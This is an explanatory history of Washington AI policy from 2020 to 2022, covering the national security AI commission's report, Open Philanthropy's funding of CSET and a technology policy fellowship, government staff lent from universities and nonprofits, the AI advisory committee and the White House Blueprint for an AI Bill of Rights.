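# AI policy in Washington before ChatGPT, 2020–2022

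## The national commission on AI and its report of March 2021

From 2020 until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a few federal offices, one national commission and the think tanks around them shaped US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). During that time, Congress passed a law on AI research, the commission published a plan of about 750 pages, the White House issued a non-binding AI bill of rights, and the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China.

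### Who makes AI policy

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates the agencies that fund research. It can publish principles but cannot regulate companies. The National Security Council (NSC), also in the White House, coordinates foreign and security policy across departments. The Commerce Department contains the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). BIS writes and enforces export controls, and NIST develops measurements and voluntary technical standards.

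Congress acts on AI mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. It has passed every year for six decades, so members attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. The act authorizes programs, but separate bills fund them, often at less than the authorized amount.

The technology was changing quickly. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", a paper OpenAI researchers published in January 2020, showed that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly with more data, computing power and parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ten times the computing power cut the error measure by roughly 11 percent. In May OpenAI followed with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters that could write plausible prose, translate, and produce simple code after seeing a few examples. It also invented facts and often failed at ordinary reasoning.

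Congress passed its main AI law of the period, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, as one division of the defense act for fiscal 2021, which took effect on January 1, 2021 over President Trump's veto of the whole bill. The law created:

- a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP, and a committee of agencies, to coordinate federal AI research
- the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an outside panel
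- a network of AI research institutes under the National Science Foundation, which funds university research
- a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for researchers.

The law also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which NIST published in January 2023. None of these provisions regulated AI companies. The law continued a research policy that both parties had supported. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* connected the new office to an executive order that Trump signed in February 2019, and pointed to two planning reports from the Obama White House in 2016.

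### The commission

The defense act for fiscal 2019 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). According to the *Preface* to its final report, Congress asked for advice on AI and national security, including competitiveness, research investment, the workforce, the risks of military use, and ethics. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners.

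Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other 13, whom NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* lists, came from a fairly narrow set of places:

- **Large technology companies:** Safra Catz (Oracle), Andrew Jassy (Amazon), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) and Andrew Moore (Google).
- **Technology investment:** Christopher Darby and Gilman Louie, the current and a former head of In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture fund.
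- **Research institutions:** Steve Chien, Kenneth Ford, José-Marie Griffiths, William Mark and Jason Matheny, the founding director of a Georgetown think tank on technology and security.
- **Former officials:** Mignon Clyburn, from the communications regulator, and Katharina McFarland, from Pentagon acquisition.

Ylli Bajraktari ran the staff as executive director, as NSCAI's *Staff List* records.

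The commissioners described transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They held five public plenary sessions and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Some of this openness was compulsory. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in 2019 and 2020 that the commission had to obey the laws on public records and open meetings.

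The commissioners voted to approve the final report on March 1, 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). Its 16 chapters fall into two parts, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The report then provides "Blueprints for Action", with steps for each department, and draft bills and executive orders that Congress and the president could adopt unchanged. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that Americans "have not yet grappled" with how deeply AI would affect their economy, security and welfare.

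### What the commissioners asked for

- **An "AI-ready" military by 2025.** NSCAI's *The Final Report* sets the goal that the foundations for widespread use of AI across the Defense Department be in place by that year. In NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the third chapter, this means troops with "baseline digital literacy" and access to the necessary infrastructure and software. The intelligence agencies were to automate many tasks fully by 2030.
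- **A White House technology council.** The vice president would lead it, and it would write a national technology strategy. The commissioners thought the subject cut across too many departments for any one of them to manage.
- **Research money.** The commissioners called $40 billion for federal AI research a "modest down payment", a phrase that VentureBeat picked out of the 756 pages. Non-defense AI research spending was to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) on research describes this as a "bold, sustained federal push".
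- **Shared research infrastructure.** University researchers would get access to compute and data that only large companies could then afford.
- **People.** The government would train its own technologists at a Digital Service Academy, modeled on the military academies, and call on others part-time through a reserve corps. Congress would double the number of employment-based green cards.
- **Chips.** The United States was to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries, through subsidies for factories at home and export limits on chipmaking equipment.

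Congress was already familiar with much of this. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (October 2020) had made 66 recommendations, including one for the White House council.

### Safety, testing and general AI

The commissioners wrote a great deal about whether AI systems would work as intended, and very little about systems more capable than people.

NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the chapter that explains the technology, presents AI as a "stack" of six elements: talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications and integration, with talent the most essential. The commissioners cited the GPT-3 paper as evidence that systems could now write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", which few had predicted five years before. They then listed the research directions they expected to matter: teamwork between humans and machines, new ways of learning,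 small devices that run AI locally, better reasoning, and more general AI. The list does not include simply making models larger, although the scaling-laws paper supported that approach and OpenAI had used it to build GPT-3.

The commission gave general AI one short entry in its report and wrote there that AI so far had shown "narrow and deep competencies" unlike those of humans. The commissioners thought breakthroughs in general AI were decades away and in no way guaranteed, but they wanted the country to keep working toward them. They expected a very large effect on the economy, society and security if anyone succeeded. The entry does not discuss whether people could control such a system.

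Chapter 4 of the NSCAI report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, discusses the dangers of AI in the most depth. The commissioners judged that well-designed autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a human authorizes their use, and that existing Pentagon procedures are good enough to ensure this. They saw little evidence that rivals had equivalent procedures, and concluded that the United States should oppose a global ban on such weapons.

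The commissioners gave three reasons against a ban on autonomous weapons: states had not agreed on a definition, nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, and Russia and China would probably sign and cheat. They held that a person must authorize an engagement but need not approve each later step, and they called a rule requiring such approval "neither realistic nor desirable".

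The commissioners worried most about escalation. Weapons might malfunction, two sides' systems might interact in untested ways, or a commander might misread a machine's action as an attack, and the speed of automated fighting would leave less time to stop. They recommended that the United States state publicly that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to do the same. They also wanted talks with both countries on AI and crisis stability, common standards with allies, and research on verification and on preventing proliferation. The phrase "loss of control" occurs once in the chapter, in the recommendation on proliferation research, and refers to autonomous weapons falling into the wrong hands or acting outside their limits. The notes draw a comparison with the locks against unauthorized arming of nuclear weapons that Washington shared with Moscow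 in the 1970s.

Critics of the chapter questioned the commissioners' confidence in autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commissioners' first judgment with the view of human rights and arms control groups that nobody can trust fully autonomous weapons to obey the laws of war. A writer for Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the causes of escalation described in the chapter also make such weapons unpredictable for civilians, and that the commissioners could have explored this further. This criticism seems right, since the commissioners used unpredictability much more to argue for talking to Moscow and Beijing than to argue about which weapons to build.

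Chapter 7, NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is the nearest thing in the report to a chapter on AI safety. The title phrase comes from an engineering standard: the more a user depends on a system, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be. The commissioners wrote that AI systems are often brittle at the edge of what they can do, that engineers struggle to tell where that edge lies, and that attackers can exploit them. Traditional testing could not give enough assurance, so "an entirely new type" of testing was necessary. They asked for:

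- more federal research on robustness, security and interpretability (methods for understanding how a system reaches its output)
- systems that check their own inputs and outputs, with an architecture that limits the damage when a component fails
- standards and metrics from NIST, refreshed regularly
- a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security, at a time when only the Defense Department had one
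- monitoring of systems in use, to catch flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters".

Much of this would also suit a far more capable system, but the commission's reasoning starts from the need to get AI adopted. The commissioners warned that if AI systems are unpredictable, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them.

*Upholding Democratic Values*, the eighth chapter of the NSCAI report, covers government use of AI on people in the United States. An agency can combine many small pieces of data into a revealing picture of one person, buy records from private companies, or act on a recommendation whose logic it cannot trace. Bias can also enter at many stages of training. The commissioners proposed better oversight, more public disclosure, testing for fairness and privacy, and a way for people to contest decisions, but declined to "draw all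 of the lines" on what agencies may do. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) highlighted the risk assessments, audits and rights of redress, and told clients that the government could later extend such rules to private companies.

The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic threats, had sent the commissioners a joint comment with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. The three groups warned of arms races, accidental escalation, proliferation and harmful accidents, and urged the government to admit the "limits of foresight" and build institutions that could adapt. Chapters 4 and 7 of the commission's report contain concerns similar to most of these.

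### What became law

Congress began adopting the commission's ideas before the final report came out. In the preface, NSCAI credited the fiscal 2021 defense act with "a number of our recommendations" but gave no count, and any count depends on how partial matches are treated. Three cases are easy to trace from NSCAI's interim report, which lists the earlier proposals. The commissioners wanted the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center to report to the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and Congress required reporting to the deputy secretary. They also proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, which Congress allowed the secretary to create. Finally, they wanted a pilot of a national research computing resource. Congress set up a task force to plan the resource, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024.

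In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, as the commission had recommended, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control such decisions. The more ambitious domestic proposals failed. Biden did not create the council, and Congress approved neither the academy nor the doubling of green cards.

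The largest law close to the commission's program was the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on August 9, 2022. It provided about $52.7 billion for semiconductors, including $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, and a 25 percent tax credit for chip factories. It also wrote the National Science Foundation's new technology directorate into law, a smaller step than the separate technology foundation the commissioners had wanted, and authorized big increases for science agencies that Congress then mostly failed to fund. The commission was only partly responsible for the law, since Congress had authorized the chip subsidies two months before the final report, and a pandemic chip shortage did much to persuade Congress to fund them. The program continued in altered form under the Trump administration, which in 2025 converted Intel's grants into a government stake of about 10 percent. Congress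 raised the tax credit to 35 percent the same year.

The commission closed in October 2021. Schmidt then founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as its head, and general AI moved to the center of its work. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on the team had followed the topic since their early days at the commission, so people there knew of the idea when the 2021 report gave it only a short entry. In November 2024, MeriTalk reported that another advisory body to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, had made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for general AI its top recommendation. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025) invokes the same model. China was still the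 competitor, as it had been in 2021, but the goal was now general AI.

### Two objections

The first objection, made in The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, is that the report would intensify a military technology race. On this view, the report strengthened a belief already common among senior officials of both parties that the United States was in a long struggle with China for supremacy and might lose. Supporters read the report the same way but approved of it. *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from CNAS, a defense think tank that Work had once led, welcomes it as the start of a national technology strategy.

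The commissioners partly answered this objection. In their 2019 interim report, they insisted that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare" and were responding to choices that rivals had made (Breaking Defense, 2019). They also wanted to keep research ties with China that benefited science, and their proposal for talks on crisis stability was serious. Still, they described the 2021 report as a whole as a strategy for "winning the AI era", and the objection fairly describes its emphasis.

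The second objection concerns money. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the government, and all had someone on a commission that recommended more government computing. VentureBeat reported that two commissioners abstained on chapters 2 and 11, which cover the Pentagon's digital foundations and federal research, over perceived conflicts of interest. Schmidt defended the report as a whole as "a distillation of hundreds and hundreds of experts". The abstentions addressed the votes on the two chapters where the conflicts were clearest, but not the commissioners' two years of influence over the rest of the report. A commercial motive, however, explains little about the nuclear pledge or the testing standards.

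### The 2025 target, seen from 2026

Progress toward an AI-ready military was slow at first. In a 2023 report on AI testing, requested by the Air Force, the National Academies found that the service had made only limited use of AI. The pace picked up in 2025. In July the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff.

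Access to software, one part of the target, therefore arrived in the last month of the target year through large language models, which the commissioners had treated as one example among many. The Pentagon moved away from the commissioners' advice on testing in May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of its operational test office by about half.

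## The think tank, the funder and the people who entered government

Jason Matheny, one of the 15 commissioners, was also the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In 2021 he and several CSET colleagues went to work at the White House. Nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that worried about AI mainly because future systems might cause a catastrophe.

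### Why the foundation paid for a think tank

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many in the movement give great weight to dangers that could affect all future generations, such as engineered pandemics or AI that humans cannot control.

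Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, explained the foundation's thinking in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published while Joe Biden was president-elect. The foundation cared about "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser's model of success was research on the security of Soviet nuclear weapons that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded in 1991. The researchers briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then wrote a law under which the United States helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads.

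Muehlhauser admitted that nobody knew what the equivalent law for AI would be. Tighter American regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. To show why this matters to a donor, he used the example of a $1 million grant with a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the grant also has a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 20 units, at $50,000 each. The foundation therefore put much of its money into research, training and advice, which could be useful whichever policy turned out to be right.

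Open Philanthropy's largest bet of this kind was CSET, for which it gave Georgetown $55 million over five years, starting in January 2019. According to its public write-up of the grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the foundation expected fast progress in AI to bring more demands for government action, with results that would depend on details no one could yet foresee. It also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, that national security officials concentrate too much on technological superiority. Being ahead does not prevent accidents or arms races, and the foundation thought a single-minded race could make both more likely. A think tank that those officials trusted might change their minds.

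In the write-up, the foundation feared that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and bring on harmful regulation. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left after about two years, and the foundation increased its support. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million in January 2021 and gave a further $38.92 million that August, for a total of about $102 million. CSET described the 2021 increase as $42 million. Press accounts that add this figure to the launch grant arrive at $97 million and leave out the January grant.

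### What CSET did for policymakers

CSET wrote reports and gave briefings for officials who had to make decisions about AI with few technical staff to ask. Matheny had run the intelligence agencies' research organization, and he hired people with similar backgrounds. Dewey Murdick, the head of data science, had been deputy chief scientist at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the main analyst of Chinese science at the CIA's open-source unit. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied Chinese AI in Beijing.

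By the time of the 2021 increase, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports on subjects including Chinese research, the AI workforce and the chip industry. The White House, the NSCAI and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had cited its work. Murdick, by then the director, credited the funding model, which he said let researchers choose important subjects without having to deliver a particular product to a client by a deadline.

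Little of this was about transformative AI. CSET came closest with its work on accidents. In a 2021 paper, *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, Zachary Arnold and Toner asked the government to fund safety research and collect information on failures. The paper dealt mostly with systems already in use or soon to be. A $2 million Hewlett Foundation grant to Georgetown University for CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity also covered accident risk. This was consistent with Muehlhauser's plan, since he was willing to fund work on immediate problems by people with no interest in transformative AI if he thought it would help later.

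CSET had another stated goal from the start, which was to prepare its own staff for policy jobs.

### The hires of 2021

Five people matter most for the rest of this history:

- **Tarun Chhabra**, a senior fellow at CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security in January 2021.
- **Jason Matheny** followed in March 2021 with three titles, which MeriTalk listed. He was OSTP's deputy director for national security, the NSC's coordinator for technology and national security, and a deputy assistant to the president on the same subjects. He left in June 2022 and went on to run RAND, a large research institute that does much of its work for the government.
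- **Ben Buchanan**, a Georgetown professor who directed CSET's program on AI and cybersecurity, joined in 2021 to work on AI policy. In 2023 he became the White House special adviser on AI.
- **Saif Khan**, a CSET researcher who studied the chip industry, joined the NSC in 2021 as a director for technology and national security.
- **Chris McGuire** came to the same NSC team from the NSCAI staff and later became its deputy senior director.

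Matheny held positions in both OSTP and the NSC, so he brought a long-standing concern about dangerous technology to both research policy and security policy. His colleagues were also well placed to influence policy, because the NSC is small and a handful of people who understand a technical subject can draft much of the government's response to it.

### How the government borrowed a professor

Buchanan did not resign from Georgetown. He came under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA), which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, states and some nonprofits. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the guidance from the government's personnel office, describes the procedure:

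1. The agency decides that it needs someone, and the person must have worked for the lending institution for at least 90 days in a career position. Universities qualify automatically, while an agency must certify other nonprofits.
2. The agency, the institution and the employee sign a written agreement on the duties, the pay and the person's right to return. The personnel office does not have to approve it.
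3. The two institutions decide who pays. The agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, and the side that benefits more should normally pay more.
4. The assignment lasts up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. It ends at once if the person leaves the original employer.

Someone on loan must obey most of the ethics laws that apply to federal employees. In particular, they may not work on a matter in which they or their home institution have a financial interest.

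In Buchanan's case, Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which relied on records released under the Freedom of Information Act. So taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid Buchanan while he was on loan. Open Philanthropy had helped build the program that made him a candidate for the job.

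### The first fellowship class

CSET placed people who already had careers in policy. Open Philanthropy also wanted to bring in scientists and engineers who did not, and in the summer of 2021 it advertised a Technology Policy Fellowship in Washington. Open Philanthropy set aside $2,869,940 for the first class, which went to the fellows, to some of their hosts and to running costs. Fifteen people started work in the summer of 2022, as Open Philanthropy announced at the time:

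| Placement | AI | Biosecurity | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 | Brookings (2), Carnegie Endowment (2), Center for Health Security (2), Center for Democracy and Technology, Center for Strategic and International Studies, CSET, Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Executive branch | 1 | 2 | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Defense Department, Department of Health and Human Services |
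| Congress | 2 | 0 | Senator Martin Heinrich, Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |

None of the 15 went to the White House or to BIS. Only one AI fellow, Lisa Einstein, went to a federal agency, CISA, where she became the first chief AI officer in 2024. Some fellows came from institutes that study catastrophic risk, while Krystal Jackson and Michael Yang had worked on bias and fairness in algorithms.

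Open Philanthropy set out the terms of its fellowship in *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for applications to the second class. Fellows on the think tank and executive tracks received about ten weeks of part-time training and then had two months to find a host. The program introduced them to hosts and coached them for interviews, but the hosts decided whom to take. The standard stipend was $105,000 a year, or $70,000 for junior fellows, plus money for health care. Fellows could serve a second term only if they, their host and Open Philanthropy all agreed.

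Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked briefly at OpenAI and then joined the team that launched CSET, ran the program. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he got the idea while hiring for CSET, when he kept meeting people who knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He had no nonprofit of his own, so Open Philanthropy housed the project while he tested it. In 2022 he co-founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon) to take it over, with launch grants from Open Philanthropy and smaller sums from other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund. The changeover was gradual, and the call for the second class, in the summer of 2022, still went out under Open Philanthropy's name.

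### Older programs and Schmidt's money

Privately paid staff were not new in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government since 1973, and a nonprofit called TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2016. The fellowship's organizers said in *AMA*, an online question session in August 2021, that the experience would closely resemble both. Unlike those programs, they said, theirs also placed people in think tanks and especially wanted fellows who shared the foundation's interest in the long-term effects of a few technologies.

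The two programs were also funded differently. At AAAS, more than 30 partner organizations choose and pay their own fellows, and AAAS helps place them. One foundation paid for all 15 fellows in the other program's 2022 class.

Eric Schmidt, the NSCAI's chair, had a more direct connection to the White House. In March 2022 Politico reported that his charity, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two OSTP staff members, and that more than a dozen of the office's roughly 140 people had ties to him. In December it reported that he was helping to fund more than two dozen jobs across the administration through the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that lent staff under the IPA. At the end of 2022, Schmidt's network was better known than Open Philanthropy's and reached further into OSTP.

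### The argument over donor influence

The dispute over Open Philanthropy came later. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon (2023) described Horizon fellows working in the offices of senators who were writing AI bills, and in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Critics of the program in his article made two separate complaints.

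Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the White House's AI bill of rights, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and compared the network to Schmidt's.

Another criticism was about money. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, in its first funding round of $124 million. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had also granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Some people in the network wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI, and Raji argued that licensing would protect the few companies able to comply.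 Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, said the fellows let the AI industry help write the laws that would govern it.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He added that rules for the most advanced systems would cost the big companies most. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Zwetsloot said that Horizon pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. He also told the Chronicle that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

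The claim about screening is weaker for the first class than for later ones. Its 2021 announcement, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, described the aim as building a community around the foundation's "longtermism-motivated work", meaning work for the benefit of the far future. Bordelon also found an August 2022 document in which the program expressed interest in candidates who shared the foundation's concerns but did not require any particular worldview. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing fellows, though the program's published preferences were the foundation's own.

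Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised the complaint about money in letters to four agencies in July 2024. In his letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he cited the reports on Schmidt and Moskovitz, concluded that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside", and asked for a list of everyone working at the department under the IPA. Cruz was mainly concerned with Biden's AI executive order of October 2023, and his letter contains little evidence about the earlier period. But he had a good point about secrecy, because agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the personnel office. The public did not learn how Georgetown and the White House had split Buchanan's pay until April 2026, about five years after he started.

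Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that President Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The newspaper noted that ties to CSET did not mean that its donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

A financial motive explains little of what happened before ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy paid for CSET two years before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic had no product on general sale until 2023. The Examiner pointed out that Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep export controls, but the rule that the administration rescinded in 2025 was issued in Biden's last days in office and was separate from the October 2022 rule. The complaint about ideas is harder to dismiss. Washington had few people who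 understood AI, and one foundation had paid for a large share of the places where officials went to find them. The ethics rules cover a borrowed employee's own finances and those of the home institution, but not a donor's opinions.

### Congress has different rules

Bordelon wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated this. This appears to be wrong for the offices of senators and representatives. The definition of agencies that may use the IPA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, includes a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, and lets the personnel office add "similar agencies". It does not mention members' offices or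 committees.

Fellows in Congress depend instead on each chamber's ethics rules. The House generally bans private subsidies for official work, but the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) allows offices to accept a fellow paid by an employer or sponsor if the program is mainly educational and gives no undue advantage to special interests. The office should not assign the fellow duties that benefit the sponsor. The Senate has a similar rule and also requires disclosure of who pays and how much.

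Enforcement was poor long before Horizon existed. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared the Senate's files with a directory of AAAS fellows from 2008 to 2018 and found that only 30 percent had filed both required forms. The House required no disclosure at all, and neither chamber asked fellowship programs who funded them. A fellow could therefore correctly name Horizon as the sponsor without mentioning Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, objected to this in 2023 when he called for "full disclosure."

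### What existed in 2022 and what came later

Much of what Bordelon described was less than a year old. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy's fellowship had two people in Congress and three in federal agencies. Their work often had little to do with existential risk. One helped run a federal program that gave out free COVID tests and masks, and the AI fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act. The campaign for licensing, the Senate's AI forums and Open Philanthropy's grants of more than $15 million to RAND all came in 2023. Matheny joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors in September of that year and stepped down within months. The people with real influence in 2022 were the small group from CSET and the NSCAI who already worked in the White House.

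Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and no longer runs a fellowship. The same year, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic.

CSET and Horizon both outlasted the Biden administration. Toner became CSET's interim executive director in September 2025. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a Founders Pledge recommendation to donors, reported that Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows and that everyone who had finished the program by then had stayed in policy or public service.

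## The advisory committee and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The people who came to the White House from CSET and the NSCAI worked mostly on security. Two other groups dealt with AI's effects on Americans. One was NAIAC, an outside committee that Congress had required in the National AI Initiative Act. The other was a small team at OSTP that wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which lists protections for people affected by automated decisions.

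### A committee with a slow start

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced NAIAC on September 8, 2021, according to Akin Gump's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Established by Department of Commerce* (2021). Her department named 27 members on April 14, 2022, and they first met on May 4, sixteen months after the act took effect. The U.S. Department of Commerce published each member's employer:

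| Background | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and a trade association | 13 | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, BSA, Credo AI, DataRobot, Google, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Parity, Salesforce, SAS Institute, Workday |
| Universities | 7 | Brooklyn Law School, Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Ohio State, Rice, Stanford, UC San Diego |
| Nonprofits, labor and policy groups | 7 | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, AIandYou, Benefits Data Trust, Data & Society, EqualAI, Markle Foundation, Special Competitive Studies Project |

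Industry representatives were one seat short of a majority on the committee. Members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which its founders had set up largely out of concern about the safety of advanced AI, and Ylli Bajraktari, who had run the NSCAI's staff. No member came from an institute that studies catastrophic risk.

*Department of Commerce Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* lists the 13 topics Congress gave the committee, including competitiveness, the workforce, research funding, international cooperation, and accountability and legal rights. None of the 13 refers to very advanced systems, although members could have raised them under "the state of science around AI".

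NAIAC published nothing in 2022. NIST's archive of the committee's work, *NAIAC* (2025), begins with the first annual report, from May 2023. A subcommittee on police use of AI, which the act also required, had no members until that spring.

In that first report, NAIAC (2023) set out 24 actions, starting with wider use of NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Several others resembled NSCAI proposals: a White House council on emerging technology, a national computing resource for researchers, and immigration rules that would attract technical talent. The committee also asked for more money to enforce civil rights law. Nextgov's *President's AI advisory committee says the government needs clearer leadership* (2023) cited the committee's figure of one attorney on the Justice Department's civil rights team for AI in fiscal 2022.

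The committee became busier after ChatGPT. It met nearly every month in its second year and issued a statement on AI and existential risk in October 2023. NAIAC's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024), a paper on AI safety, said the subject had become "a foremost concern" for policymakers "in recent months". In January 2025 the committee approved ten priorities for the incoming president (FedScoop, 2025) and pointed out that its mandate matched the AI goals of his first term. By July 2025 NIST listed no further meetings. A House subcommittee held a hearing in January 2026 to prepare for renewing the act that created the committee.

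### How OSTP wrote the Blueprint

In October 2021 Eric Lander, the head of OSTP, and his deputy Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, published an article in WIRED calling for a bill of rights for the age of AI. They suggested that the government could enforce it by refusing to buy products that violated the rights, requiring its contractors to respect them, or adopting new laws. Lander resigned in February 2022 after a White House inquiry found that he had mistreated staff, and Nelson ran the office for most of the remaining work.

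OSTP spent a year consulting the public through six panel discussions, listening sessions, private meetings and a formal request for information. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer wrote in their announcement of the result that they had heard from hundreds of people, from high school students to chief executives, and that nearly all wanted clear federal leadership. People who take part in such consultations are probably more likely than most to want federal leadership.

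Computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who both helped write the Blueprint, had worked together on methods for detecting bias in algorithms. Their field clearly influenced the text, which covers testing in far more detail than most statements of principle do.

### The five principles

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the 73-page *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on October 4, 2022. The principles take up only a few pages, and most of the rest is a technical companion with steps for developers. The principles apply to any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities, or access to critical resources and services.

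- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people a system will affect, test it in realistic conditions, compare it with the procedure it would replace, and monitor it after release. They should give independent evaluators access. If the results are bad enough, they should not release the system, or should withdraw it.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Developers should check whether a system treats people worse because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. They should also look for proxies, meaning data that stand in for such a trait, and publish an assessment where possible.
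- **Data privacy.** Developers should collect only the data they need for a specific purpose, ask permission in plain language, and let people withdraw it. Data on health, work, education, criminal justice and finance need extra protection.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know that a system is in use, who is responsible for it, and why it produced a particular result.
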